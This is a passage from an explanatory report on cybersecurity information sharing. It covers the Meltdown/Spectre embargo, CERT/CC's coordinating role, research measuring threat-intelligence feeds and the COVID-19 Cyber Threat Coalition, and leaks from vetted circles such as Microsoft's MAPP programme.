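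Intel, the largest maker of the affected processors, ran much of the embargo. It gave its account in a letter to Congress (Intel, 2018), and Gleixner's slides list when other makers learned of the problem.

| Date | Who learned of the flaws | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Intel and other affected makers | Google's Project Zero reported the flaws and later extended its 90-day limit to 9 January 2018 |
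| August | Microsoft, Apple and others | Embargo |
| September | Red Hat, SUSE and other Linux companies | Each dealt with a separate team at Intel and could not talk to the others |
| October | Some Linux kernel developers | A partial account of Meltdown only |
| 3 January 2018 | The public, US-CERT and CERT/CC | The embargo ended six days early |

Gleixner's list starts in July, a month later than Intel's, but follows the same order. Once mitigations were ready, Intel also told some computer manufacturers and cloud providers, who had to test and install them.

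The secrecy slowed the repair. eWeek reported that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, complained at a conference that some kernel developers heard nothing until 25 October, and then only rumours. Normally the kernel's security team brings in whoever it needs and works with all the Linux companies together. Even inside Google, according to the Linux news site LWN, a developer named Cook had to get approval before colleagues could learn of the flaws. Work on the kernel seemed to speed up after he made sure, around late October, that its maintainers knew.

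Intel told no government about Spectre and Meltdown before the news broke, though it had planned to do so before 9 January. According to MeriTalk, Senator John Thune said that only IBM reported contacting the US government in advance, and that no maker had asked CERT/CC for help. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reported that senators were also angry about a report that Intel had told Chinese customers first. That claim remains uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* called it a rumour and noted that Intel's letter named no Chinese firms.

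The repair work gave the secret away because Linux developers publish their changes as they make them. By November 2017 outsiders could see hurried work on the kernel's memory management code. Willison (2018) recounts that one observer thought the patches had "all the markings of a security patch" written against a deadline. Other researchers were also finding the flaws on their own, so attackers might have done so too. Michael Schwarz and his colleagues at Graz University of Technology finished a working attack on 3 December and emailed Intel the same day, but waited nine days for a reply, according to Changelog's *Keeping Spectre Secret*.

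The Register, a technology news site, reported the problem in early January. According to SecurityWeek, the companies moved publication forward from 9 to 3 January because experts had worked out that operating system makers were preparing patches for a serious processor flaw. So the embargo seems to have failed without any member deliberately breaking it.

The early end caught many defenders unprepared. By 4 January several programmers had demonstrated proofs of concept, and Amazon and Google were rushing to patch their data centres, according to Fortune (2018). Manion says that organisations spent considerable effort trying to understand the flaws and diverted attention from possibly more urgent problems. Some of the patches were also bad:

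- an early Microsoft update for Windows 7 and Server 2008 let any user take complete control of the computer
- other Windows updates stopped some computers with AMD processors from starting
- Intel's own updates made machines unstable, and it began reissuing them in February, according to IT Pro's *Meltdown and Spectre* (2018)

Losing six days out of roughly six months does not account for all of this. Manion attributes the faulty patches mainly to the complexity of the problem, and only in some cases to a lack of time. Most of the surprised organisations had not been told in advance and would have been just as surprised on 9 January. The governments that Intel meant to brief are the clearest exception. Intel wrote that it had no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws before publication, and that significant fixes were already in place when the news broke.

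Intel defended telling so few people by arguing that telling infrastructure operators earlier would not have produced fixes any faster and would have made a leak more likely. That is a reasonable argument for not telling people who could not help write the fix, but it doesn't explain why Intel kept the Linux companies that could help from working together. Manion thought the process was "reasonably successful" but focused too much on avoiding leaks. He would have told more makers and the US government sooner, and he doubted that a secret of this size could survive a long embargo.

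### The case for and against a CERT as the hub

A CERT has no product to sell, so competing companies can each tell it things that they would not tell one another. Sridhar and colleagues note that several CERT/CC staff had coordinated the handling of flaws for 15 to 20 years. CERT/CC works with national teams in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands to reach makers that it doesn't know. Its usual practice would have been to tell a wider group than the companies did in 2017, and it could have prepared accurate advice for the day of publication. Much of this argument comes from Manion, who had an interest in it as a CERT/CC manager.

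Intel's later conduct suggests that a manufacturer can also coordinate the fix for a flaw. When another processor flaw, L1TF, came up in 2018, Intel told the Linux developers earlier and let everyone involved talk to each other, and the work went better. Gleixner (2018), in *Handling of embargoed security issues*, concluded that success depends on how well the owner of the problem coordinates. Another developer in the same discussion praised Microsoft for coordinating the response to a different processor flaw "remarkably well". Isolating the people who had to write the fixes may therefore have been a bigger mistake in 2017 than doing without a CERT.

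A CERT can also be slow. Most coordination is manual, and CERT/CC declines cases for lack of time. Its 45-day deadline would not have suited Meltdown and Spectre. Counted from June 2017, it would have expired that summer, months before the fixes were ready. The policy allows later dates, but CERT/CC would have had to agree to a much longer embargo while also telling more people.

Coordination through CERT/CC also depends on makers' goodwill. CERT/CC can't make a company report a flaw to it, and in 2017 none of the large ones did. Companies with their own response teams may see little reason to involve anyone else, which fits the finding that CERT/CC mostly helps less experienced makers. Sridhar and colleagues see this as a success, because public money built up expertise that companies then developed for themselves.

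Public funding is also a weakness. CERT/CC's slides *NC3 Vulnerability Management* (2017) list the Department of Homeland Security as a significant sponsor, and the department also funded the email study. A change in one government's budget could therefore weaken a service that makers around the world use. Some makers may also be reluctant to report flaws to a body with government ties, because governments regulate companies and may want flaws for purposes other than defence. Advance notice to governments can also come too late. Microsoft's programme sends it five days before publication, which in this case would have been a day after the news broke.

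Manion doesn't think one global coordinator could handle every large case, and suggests a more formal network of national teams or a body independent of any government. Some cooperation between national teams continues. On 15 July 2026, CISA, which took over US-CERT's functions in 2018, published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (CISA, 2026) with the US National Security Agency and the Japanese and Dutch teams, among others. The guide is about organisations setting up their own programmes for receiving reports. More such programmes would spare CERT/CC many simple cases between one researcher and one maker. They would help less with a flaw in a part that hundreds of companies share, because somebody would still have to find all the companies and get them to agree on a date.

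## How much defensive benefit sharing delivers

A shared warning that prevents a break-in leaves little trace, so researchers have mostly studied feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators. They check how much a feed covers, how early its entries appear and how many are correct. Even this work is scarce. Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016) wrote in *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* that little research had quantified the benefits of sharing. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, described research on large sharing arrangements as "extremely sparse".

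### How little each defender sees

Different feeds rarely list the same indicators, which is the main reason to think that pooling them would help. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the most expensive commercial feeds, which cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, also overlap so little. Like vetted sharing groups, the vendors of these feeds usually screen who gets access, so that attackers can't easily see that they have been detected. The licences also keep researchers out, so one member of the research team got access as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two market leaders, analysed the data on its premises and gave the rest of the team only aggregate results.

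Between 2013 and 2018 the two vendors published 7,308 reports with 420,173 indicators. Both claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5% of the file fingerprints, 2.8% of the network addresses and 4.0% of the domain names for those groups appeared in both feeds. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the slower one published it more than a month later on average, though this figure is based on only 44 indicators. The paid feeds had even less in common with free ones. Of nearly 188,000 indicators that four free feeds published in October 2018, at most 13 also appeared in a paid feed during the surrounding five months.

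The simplest explanation is that each vendor misses most of the indicators attackers use. In that five-month sample, 13% of the first vendor's indicators also appeared in the second vendor's feed, and 1.3% of the second vendor's appeared in the first's. If the vendors found their indicators independently, the first vendor's list is a random sample of everything the attackers used, so the second vendor covered about 13% of the total. By the same reasoning, the first vendor covered about 1.3%, and the two together covered about 14%.

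Independence is a shaky assumption. If both vendors watch the same busy places, they will agree more often than chance would suggest, and their real coverage is lower than 14%. If their clients are in different countries or industries, they will agree less often, and their real coverage is higher. Strict matching can't explain the low overlap, because the researchers deliberately used generous rules, such as treating an indicator as valid for 360 days. But they saw only two vendors, and only the topics that one customer bought from them.

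On these figures, a merged feed would help the first vendor's customers a great deal and the second vendor's customers very little. This helps explain why companies that share with one another often insist that everyone contributes.

Poor coverage didn't seem to trouble customers much. In interviews, 14 security professionals who used paid feeds, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan, cared more about their analysts' time. A short, well-chosen list produced fewer false alarms to investigate. Customers also used the vendors' reports to understand which attackers might target them, to inform business decisions and to explain to clients why an alert had gone off. Counting indicators alone doesn't measure these benefits.

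Phishing shows more clearly the harm of withholding data. A phishing site imitates a bank's login page to collect passwords, and specialist companies find such sites and get them removed. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues cite earlier research in which these companies missed a large portion of the sites aimed at their own customers, even though their competitors had found them. A fake page could stay online because only a rival of the company responsible for removing it knew its address. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton estimated the harm from this kind of withholding in a 2008 paper. Phishing is a favourable case for sharing, because a removed site can't hurt anybody and criminals learn little from a leaked list except that someone has found their page.

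### Whether one victim's attacker turns up at another

Low overlap between feeds could also mean that attackers use different addresses against each target. In that case, even a complete report of one break-in would list nothing the next victim could block. Thomas, Amira and colleagues (2016), in *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, measured how often the same addresses come back. They couldn't get representative data from existing exchanges, which were new and open only by invitation, so they built an experimental exchange inside Google.

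Researchers treated six Google services, including Gmail, YouTube and the system that registers new accounts, as if they were members of a sharing group. Between 7 and 21 April 2015, the services reported about 45 million network addresses for abuse such as spam, fake accounts and malicious websites. The researchers then calculated how much of the abusive traffic reaching each service came from addresses that the other services had also reported within the same 24 hours.

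Sharing could have let an average service block 14% of its abusive traffic. The best result was 13% for Gmail spam and 43% for fake accounts. The 43% comes from addresses that had failed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Many honest people also fail these puzzles, and counting only addresses that failed more than 90% of their attempts reduced the figure to 10%.

Blocking addresses also harms legitimate users, because many people can share one address. About 62% of the abusive addresses also carried legitimate traffic, and a service that blocked every address the others reported could have turned away 6% to 16% of its legitimate new users. The researchers regard these figures as upper bounds, since some of those users may have been undetected abusers. They recommend using shared reports as one of several signals in a program that decides what to block.

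Speed matters because addresses move quickly between devices. Two thirds of the abusive addresses were active on only one day of the fortnight, and a device that went online every day used 20 different addresses on average. A report that arrives the next day may therefore identify someone else's computer. The most active 1% of abusive addresses produced between 48% and 82% of the abuse at each service and tended to stay active longer, so a sharing group could get much of the benefit by concentrating on them.

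An ISAC could do better or worse than 14%. Sharing was unusually easy in the experiment because Google's teams work for one employer, so they didn't have to worry about rivals or consult lawyers, and every report was put into the same format. On the other hand, the teams faced quite different kinds of abuse, while two banks may well face the same gang using the same tools. The study also covers bulk abuse, in which criminals reuse machines because they need millions of them. An intruder targeting one bank has less reason to reuse anything.

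### The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition

The pandemic let researchers observe thousands of people sharing information about cyber threats. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist at the company Sophos, founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition on 19 March 2020 to catch criminals and hostile states exploiting the crisis. Anyone could join its Slack workspace, and more than 4,000 people and organisations signed up within three months.

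The coalition's main product was a blocklist, a free list of malicious domains that anybody could load into a filter. In May the coalition reported that more than 60,000 network addresses had fetched its lists. Built In's *How the Cyber Threat Coalition Fights Pandemic-Inspired Cybercrime* named the Cleveland Clinic and Denver Health among the users, along with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that passed the benefit on to their own customers. Because one defender may use several addresses and many defenders may share one, the count is a poor measure of how many organisations the list protected.

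Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the workspace openly as researchers, tracked the blocklist and found that volunteers contributed very little of it. The coalition admitted 738 people to the group where members could submit indicators, but only 47 submitted any, and ten of them supplied 90% of the total. Only 5.14% of the domains from this group reached the blocklist, where they made up 1.23% of the entries. Most of the other entries came from security companies, including Symantec, Microsoft and Cofense.

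The coalition's quality checks excluded most of the volunteers' domains. The coalition looked up each submission on VirusTotal and counted how many security products flagged it.

- If ten or more products flagged a domain, it went on the list automatically.
- If fewer than four did, the coalition dropped it.
- Domains in between went to a small group of volunteers, who probably couldn't keep up.

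These rules meant that a domain normally had to be widely known before the coalition would warn anyone about it, but they also kept mistakes rare. In May 2020 the researchers visited 250 domains within four hours of their listing and judged only three (1%) to be legitimate. When they did the same with a pandemic-themed list from the company DomainTools, they judged 13% to be legitimate, including a domain belonging to a welding supplier in Wuhan. But the DomainTools list also contained more pandemic-related abuse, 6% against 2%.

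The checks also skewed the list away from its subject, COVID-19. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of its domains concerned the pandemic, depending on the counting method, and more domains contained the word "whatsapp" than pandemic keywords. Ordinary phishing sites passed easily because security products could already recognise them.

To measure what the list added, the researchers checked whether anyone had acted against each domain before the coalition listed it, for example a registrar suspending it or a browser warning users about it. This had happened for 58.4% of all the listed domains but only 25.1% of the COVID-19 domains, so the coalition was ahead of existing defences on about three quarters of those. That is good evidence that pooling helps most when a threat is new and existing defences do not yet cover it.

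This benefit was small in absolute terms because the list had drifted away from COVID-19. Out of every 1,000 domains on the list, about 416 were ahead of existing defences, but only 14 to 36 concerned COVID-19, and roughly 10 to 27 of those were ahead. Nearly all of the list's head start therefore came from generic abuse unrelated to the coalition's purpose.

Being ahead also doesn't necessarily prevent harm. When the researchers visited the 250 domains, 71% were unavailable, and few had changed status a week later. Blocking a site that is already offline protects nobody, although some may have been online briefly before the visit. The researchers couldn't tell how many people would have reached a given site without the list.

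Because anyone could join the coalition, it couldn't rely on who had sent a report. It had to check every item, and its check discarded most of what was new. One reason to vet members is that a circle can then accept a report because it trusts the sender, and pass on a warning before ten security products agree. The coalition eventually began to take the sender into account too. Its administrators considered Cofense reliable but saw that its indicators were failing the VirusTotal test, so they lowered the threshold for trusted sources. The coalition also had its own vetted circle of more than 100 volunteers, whose identities it had verified through their social media profiles. They could share more sensitive data in private channels, but the published measurements do not cover what they exchanged.

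Activity in the workspace peaked about ten days after the launch. In June the coalition began letting any member review doubtful domains, which might have solved the bottleneck, but by then most members had drifted away. In October 2020 the organisers wrote in Sophos' *Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* that they planned to make the coalition permanent and would "hit the ground running" in the next crisis. The following February its only announcement described the coalition as in "low battery mode".

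### How fast and how accurate public records are

The coalition ran for a few months in unusual conditions, whereas *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) covers routine sharing over a longer period, using records collected from ten public sources between October 2014 and April 2023. All the records were in STIX, a standard format that lets one organisation's software read another's threat reports. Removing duplicates reduced the 10.4 million records to about 6.4 million.

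The sources together published an average of only 2,063 distinct records a day, while the testing company AV-TEST registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily. These counts overstate the gap, because criminals automatically generate huge numbers of near-identical programs, and a single rule that recognises the whole family would cover them all. But the public records contained hardly any such rules. Only 0.09% of the indicators in the older version of the format came with one. Most of the others were simple traces, chiefly file fingerprints and web addresses, and a fingerprint becomes useless as soon as the criminals alter the file.

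How quickly indicators appeared depended on their type. About 72% of web addresses appeared in the public records on or before the day they reached VirusTotal, which is fast enough to be useful. File fingerprints usually came much later. Only two of the ten sources listed the first known samples of Mirai, which took over household devices such as cameras, and WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread around the world in 2017. Those two sources listed the Mirai sample 43 and 55 days after it first appeared on VirusTotal, and the WannaCry sample after 96 and 109 days. Later variants took between 10 and 50 days on average. According to research that the study cites, more than half of malicious programs are active for only 24 hours.

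Jin and colleagues also checked whether the indicators pointed to anything malicious by looking up about 673,000 of them from 2020 and 2021 on three scanning services. The results on VirusTotal varied widely.

| Kind of indicator | Number checked | Flagged by at least one product on VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses of particular pages | 377,857 | 97% |
| File fingerprints | 88,470 | 78% |
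| Network addresses | 43,537 | 51% |
| Domain names | 163,121 | 40% |

An unflagged indicator may still be correct, because about a fifth of the files were missing from VirusTotal, and a network address may have been dangerous when someone reported it but harmless by the time the researchers checked. Still, the last two rows are a problem for a defender who blocks everything in the feed, since half or more of the entries lack any confirmation.

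The descriptions were less reliable than the traces. In 19% of the records meant to name an attacker, the name belonged to a program or a technique. Producers often wrote useful details, such as how the attack worked, in free text that another organisation's software can't process, so an analyst has to read the record. This removes the main advantage of a standard format.

VirusTotal products flagged 99.8% of the web addresses whose producer was named and 78% of those without a named producer. This gap may not justify the lower confidence in anonymous reports that Johnson and colleagues describe, because essentially all of the named records came from PhishTank, a project in which volunteers report phishing sites and vote on one another's reports. The gap may only reflect how well PhishTank checks its entries. An ISAC that checks reports before removing the victim's name might do equally well.

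### From feeds to vetted circles

These studies measured feeds, but a vetted group is supposed to offer more than that. A member might describe how an intruder moved through its network, answer questions on a call and admit that nobody had been watching a particular alarm. The table shows what the researchers could observe.

| Study | Who could see the data | What it consisted of | What the researchers learned about its use |
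|---|---|---|---|
| Bouwman and colleagues, 2020 | Paying customers | Indicators attached to vendors' reports | 14 interviews |
| Thomas and colleagues | Google staff | Network addresses | A calculation of what services could have blocked |
| Bouwman and colleagues, 2022 | Anyone | Domain names | The coalition's count of addresses fetching the lists |
| Jin and colleagues | Anyone | Mostly file fingerprints and web addresses | Nothing |

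None of these studies examined confidential accounts of incidents inside an ISAC, so they are only indirect evidence on whether vetted circles protect their members. Some of their results apply to such circles better than others.

The findings on indicators probably transfer quite well, because ISACs also deal mostly in indicators. A network address that changes hands within a day does so whether a public website or an ISAC lists it. If anything, delay is a greater problem for an ISAC, because its members have to remove sensitive details and the centre may have to process the report before anyone else sees it. If an address is useful for 24 hours and this handling takes 18, members get at most six hours of protection.

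The case for keeping indicators secret is also weaker when they are short-lived. Publishing an address today changes little if the attacker was going to abandon it tomorrow. Secrecy matters more for unpatched flaws and details of a victim's network, which the feed studies barely cover.

An industry circle may have better coverage than a general feed because its members are similar, so an attacker who has worked out how to rob one has a good reason to try the next. In interviews from 2020, a team leader at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that its network of companies in the same industry "quite often" had information earlier than the paid vendors. Earlier information is the advantage claimed for vetted circles, but this is one person's impression of one network, and nobody compared the dates.

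Vetted circles can also do worse than feeds, because a circle relies on its members while a public source can draw on anyone, including researchers who have never heard of the victim. If many members stay quiet, as most of the 738 people in the coalition's submission group did, the circle depends on a few active ones.

An ISAC's alerts are therefore worth paying for only to the extent that they contain something its members would not have received for free, or would have received too late. A centre could measure this by checking how many of its indicators had already appeared in public sources when it sent them, and how far ahead it was on the rest. The researchers who tracked the coalition made this comparison for its blocklist, and an ISAC could publish the resulting percentages without revealing any indicators or incidents.

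### Comparing members with non-members

The most direct test of an ISAC would compare break-ins at its members with those at similar non-members. None of the studies above does this, and it would be hard to do convincingly.

ISAC members tend to have more security staff, which would make them safer even if the ISAC did nothing. Many are also bigger and richer, which makes them more attractive to attackers. These differences bias comparisons between members and non-members in opposite directions, and researchers can't assume that they cancel out.

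Members may also notice more of their own break-ins. Suppose that in one year intruders get into 60 of 1,000 members and 100 of 1,000 non-members. If members discover 80% of their break-ins and non-members 40%, members will record 48 incidents and non-members 40. A study that relies on reported incidents would make members look worse off, even though their break-in rate is 40% lower. Members may discover more break-ins because of the ISAC's alerts, so the bias can grow as the ISAC becomes more useful.

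Prevented attacks leave almost no record. When a member blocks an address from an alert, its filter may log a refused connection among the huge number it refuses every day, but the log doesn't show whether that connection would have led to a theft. A repaired flaw leaves even less evidence, because an attacker who scans the network and finds nothing to exploit moves on without revealing its plan.

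Some of the benefit also reaches non-members. A security provider that belongs to an ISAC can use an AMBER report to protect its clients, and vendors build shared indicators into products that anyone can buy, as the members of the Cyber Threat Alliance did with the coalition's blocklist. If this makes non-members safer, comparing them with members understates how effective the ISAC is.

A study would also need many organisations, because serious break-ins are fairly rare. To distinguish a yearly rate of 4% from one of 5% by the usual statistical standards, it would need about 6,700 organisations in each group. That is almost the whole membership of FS-ISAC in 2017, and most ISACs are much smaller. Researchers could collect several years of data, but the attacks and the membership would change over that time. Researchers would also need the names of members and their incidents, which ISACs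 promise to protect.

Following the same organisation before and after it joins an ISAC would remove some of the differences between members and non-members. But if organisations tend to join shortly after a bad incident, their next year would probably be better anyway, and the comparison would overstate the ISAC's benefit.

Experiments with a control group, like the one Li and colleagues ran, would be more reliable. An ISAC could hardly withhold an urgent alert from half its members, but it could safely vary other things, such as whether an alert arrives by email or telephone, or whether members get a reminder after two days. This would measure how many members act in time, but not how many break-ins the alert prevented.

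A study could also compare individual cases instead of organisations' general safety records. Moore and Clayton did this for phishing in 2011, comparing sites that appeared on public lists with sites that did not. An ISAC could take one campaign that hit dozens of its members and compare those attacked before the alert with those attacked afterwards. The order of attacks is not random, since attackers may start with the easiest targets, but it depends less on the quality of a member's security staff than the decision to join an ISAC does. Members would have to report failed attacks to the ISAC as well as successful ones.

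## How details leak from vetted circles

Members of a vetted circle are better off than other defenders only while attackers lack the details. Details have got out when a member passed them on, when an intruder or a configuration mistake opened the circle's own systems, and when outsiders worked them out for themselves. The harm depended largely on who got them, since a leak to a public mailing list at least warns defenders, which a leak to a spy agency does not.

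### Unpublished advisories from CERT/CC

In March 2003 someone using the name Hack4life posted three unpublished CERT/CC reports to Full-Disclosure, a public mailing list about security flaws. The posts appeared on 15 and 16 March, according to eWeek's *CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process*. The reports described flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic; Kerberos, which checks users' identities on a network; and Sun's XDR code, which many Unix programs used.

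The leak forced those involved to hurry. According to its record of what appears to be the Kerberos flaw, CERT/CC (2003) notified the Linux distributor Debian on 5 March. The official advisory and patch came out on 17 March, two days after the leak, and the Sun advisory followed on 19 March. According to Information Security News, Tom Yu, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked for his paper to be removed from the list's archive, but subscribers would already have had copies.

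Hack4life continued on 21 March, posting an internal CERT/CC email and promising more documents every week, according to *More CERT Documents Leaked* (Fisher, 2003). In June an advisory about PDF readers appeared on the list, and CERT/CC was still looking for the source.

The evidence suggests that the leaks came from makers that received early notice. Hack4life described the March reports as drafts "sent to a vendor before release", and *Researcher Leaks CERT Bulletin* (Fisher, 2003) reports that CERT/CC officials said the text leaked in June came from a message to makers. But an employee could have forwarded the messages, or an intruder could have been reading a maker's mail. CERT/CC couldn't exclude the culprit from the circle without knowing who it was, and the same problem arises when someone breaches the Traffic Light Protocol.

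No attacks between the leaks and the patches seem to have become known, which is weak evidence that there were none. The embargo probably helped even though it failed. If CERT/CC had published the Kerberos flaw on 5 March and the patch had taken just as long, users would have been exposed to a public flaw for 12 days instead of two.

### How Microsoft warns security companies

Microsoft runs the best-documented vetted circle for unpublished flaws. It announced the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) at a security conference in August 2008 (Bekker, 2008, *More Equal than Others*). Microsoft normally releases patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, while many customers take days or weeks to install it. If the makers of antivirus programs and network filters hear of the flaw slightly earlier, they can start blocking attacks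 on the day the patch comes out.

In 2012, Microsoft gave its partners an explanation of each flaw, the steps to trigger it, advice on detecting attacks and a proof-of-concept file, according to iTnews' *Chinese firm leaked RDP exploit code*. An attacker needs little more than this.

Microsoft's checks are correspondingly strict. Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell products that protect Microsoft's customers, and not sell attack tools. They must also declare any duty to report flaws to third parties. Partners have to build their own protections from the material. They must report on the quality of the information ten days after a release, and on the flaws they covered 30 days after it. Microsoft can suspend or expel partners that fall short, including those that never use the details.

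Microsoft divided partners into four tiers as of July 2026:

| Tier | Notice before the patches | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Partners that a law or policy obliges to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Partners without such a duty who are starting out |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced partners who share threat data and have no such duty |
| Validate | Not published | Invited partners who test Microsoft's guidance |

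### The 2012 leak and the expulsion

On 13 March 2012, Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Two days later, it learned of public code that crashed unpatched machines. The code's details appeared to match what Microsoft had given MAPP partners, according to its *Proof of Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012). Burt's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group* (2012) reported that the code had turned up on a Chinese-language forum.

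On 3 May Microsoft named Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese firewall maker, as the culprit. Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that the company had broken its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the programme. Microsoft also tightened its controls starting with the May release but gave no details.

The DPTech leak is the only MAPP leak that Microsoft has confirmed and attributed to a named partner, and the visible harm was small. The code could crash a computer but not take it over, and at the time Microsoft knew of no public code that could. Customers also had a patch and a quick workaround. Publishing the whole package on 13 March would have made the code public only two days before Microsoft learned of the public code on 15 March, but DPTech could have passed it to someone else before then.

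### The Exchange attacks of 2021

Microsoft suspected its partners again in 2021, when a Chinese espionage group it called Hafnium broke into Exchange email servers around the world. Microsoft told its top tier of partners about one of the flaws around 18 February and released patches on 2 March, according to TechCentral, citing four people familiar with the investigation. The attacks spread widely from about 28 February, and security firms found that the attackers' tools resembled the proof of concept Microsoft had sent to partners, SiliconANGLE (2021) reported. The inquiry focused on at least two Chinese companies.

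A leak can't explain how Hafnium first learned of the flaws. According to Nick Weaver's account, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*, two groups of researchers detected the attackers on 5 and 6 January, about six weeks before the notice to partners. At most, a leak explains why the attackers went from a few careful break-ins to a rush in late February. Weaver allowed that they may instead have guessed a patch was coming and wanted to use the flaws while they still worked.

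Secrecy left users at risk here whether or not anyone leaked. From January the attackers could read some organisations' email while other users had no warning. An early public warning would have helped the most likely targets take precautions, but it could also have started the rush of attacks weeks before any patch existed.

### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

The same suspicion arose in 2025 over SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. In May, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a SharePoint flaw at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the security company Trend Micro. Microsoft notified MAPP partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. ProPublica reported that attackers were exploiting SharePoint weaknesses by 7 July and that Microsoft released its patch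 on 8 July.

If a partner was the source, the leak probably came from one of the two earlier notices, because attacks were already under way the day the last one went out. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) reports that at least 19 of the roughly 100 partners were Chinese companies, and Microsoft blamed the attacks on hackers working for the Chinese state.

Dustin Childs, who works for Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, told The Register that the details had leaked at some point, according to Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers*. He pointed out that the attackers' method both worked before the patch and got around it, which suggests that they knew what the patch would change.

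That is a reasonable inference, but if the incomplete patch blocked only the method shown at the contest, a group that had found a slightly different method on its own would have got past it without knowing anything about the patch. MAPP partners were also not the only people who knew, since the researcher, the contest's organisers and Microsoft's own staff had known for weeks.

The attacks hit more than 400 agencies and companies, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons. A leak could explain some of this damage, but not all of it. The US Energy Department, which includes that agency, told Cyber Security News that the attacks began affecting it on 18 July, ten days after the first patch. A complete patch on 8 July might have protected it. Publishing the flaw on 24 June would probably have been worse than any leak to a single group,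 because any criminal could have used it for two weeks before a patch existed.

### What Microsoft changed for Chinese partners

In July 2025 Microsoft stopped giving proofs of concept to partners in countries where they have to report flaws to the government. In China, a 2021 law requires companies and researchers who identify a flaw to tell a ministry within 48 hours. Chinese partners had previously received at least 24 hours' notice of flaws before the patches came out. According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), the affected partners would now receive only a general written description, at the same time as the patches. Microsoft's 2026 rules allow them six hours' notice, so either the company relaxed the limit slightly or its spokesman had simplified the policy.

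The length of notice matters partly because of the law. A partner that hears of a flaw two weeks before the patch may have to report it to the government long before users can protect themselves, whereas one that hears six hours ahead can wait until well after the patch comes out. It's less clear that a company has "identified" a flaw in the legal sense if Microsoft told it about the flaw. A company can also report before the 48-hour deadline. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, argued that Chinese partners have to respond to incentives from their government. Withholding the proof of concept may therefore protect users more than shortening the notice does.

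The think tank FDD (2025) wrote that the decision "appears to confirm" that Beijing passes MAPP information to its hackers. Microsoft has not said so. Its spokesman, David Cuddy, mentioned "multiple working theories" about the SharePoint attacks and did not comment on what the inquiry had found. The law is a good reason to limit what these partners receive even if none of them has leaked anything. Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich, who studies Chinese cyberattacks, thought public attention had also pressured Microsoft.

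Chinese companies were still in the programme in June 2026, when Microsoft's published list of partners included Alibaba, Baidu and Antiy Labs. Keeping them at the lowest tier preserves some protection for their customers, who also run Windows. But those customers' filters will be ready later than other people's, which gives attackers from any country more time to reach them.

### Break-ins and open doors

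A circle whose members are all honest can still leak if it keeps their messages on a poorly secured computer. This happened to vendor-sec, a private mailing list where Linux distributors and other vendors discussed unpublished flaws. On 3 March 2011 its moderator, Marcus Meissner, told a public list that he had found a break-in the week before. Meissner (2011) wrote in *Vendor-sec hosting and future of closed lists* that the intruder had probably been reading the list's email since 20 January, and perhaps longer. The machine was old, and its volunteer administrators no longer had time to keep it secure.

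Meissner removed the intruder's hidden access and advised members to stop sending embargoed flaws to the list. The next day he reported that the intruder had read the announcement, broken in again and destroyed the installation, and he declared the list finished. For about five weeks, at least one attacker may have known about flaws that users of the affected software had not heard of. Nobody could say whether the intruder used any of them. In the discussion that followed on the public oss-sec list, a participant asked whether the whole archive would now surface and was told that it might or might not.

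Immediate publication would probably have been worse, since most makers would have had no patch ready. Some participants therefore still wanted a closed list. They argued that without one, a person who found a flaw would tell an arbitrary selection of distributors.

The BlueLeaks breach of June 2020 began at Netsential, a web contractor for several American fusion centers. These state-run offices exchange law enforcement and public safety information with other authorities and companies. According to The Hacker News (2020), an intruder took over one Netsential customer's account and used the website's upload feature to steal other customers' data. A group called DDoSecrets then published hundreds of thousands of documents.

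KrebsOnSecurity (2020) obtained an internal analysis in which the fusion centers' national association confirmed that the files were genuine and covered almost 24 years. The files contained bank account numbers, personal data and images of suspects, according to SC Media's *BlueLeaks files expose data from law enforcement fusion centers*. DDoSecrets saw a public benefit in what they revealed about the police. But these details don't become outdated as a network address does, and a suspect who turned out to be innocent can't undo the exposure. Limiting how long the contractor kept old files would have reduced the harm from the break-in.

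In December 2022 an impostor got through the vetting at InfraGard, the FBI's network for sharing threat information with companies. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that the FBI had approved an account the impostor opened in the name of a financial company's chief executive. On 10 December a seller on a criminal forum offered the contact details of more than 80,000 members, for $50,000 according to Fortune (2022). The hackers were still sending messages to members through the InfraGard portal when the story broke.

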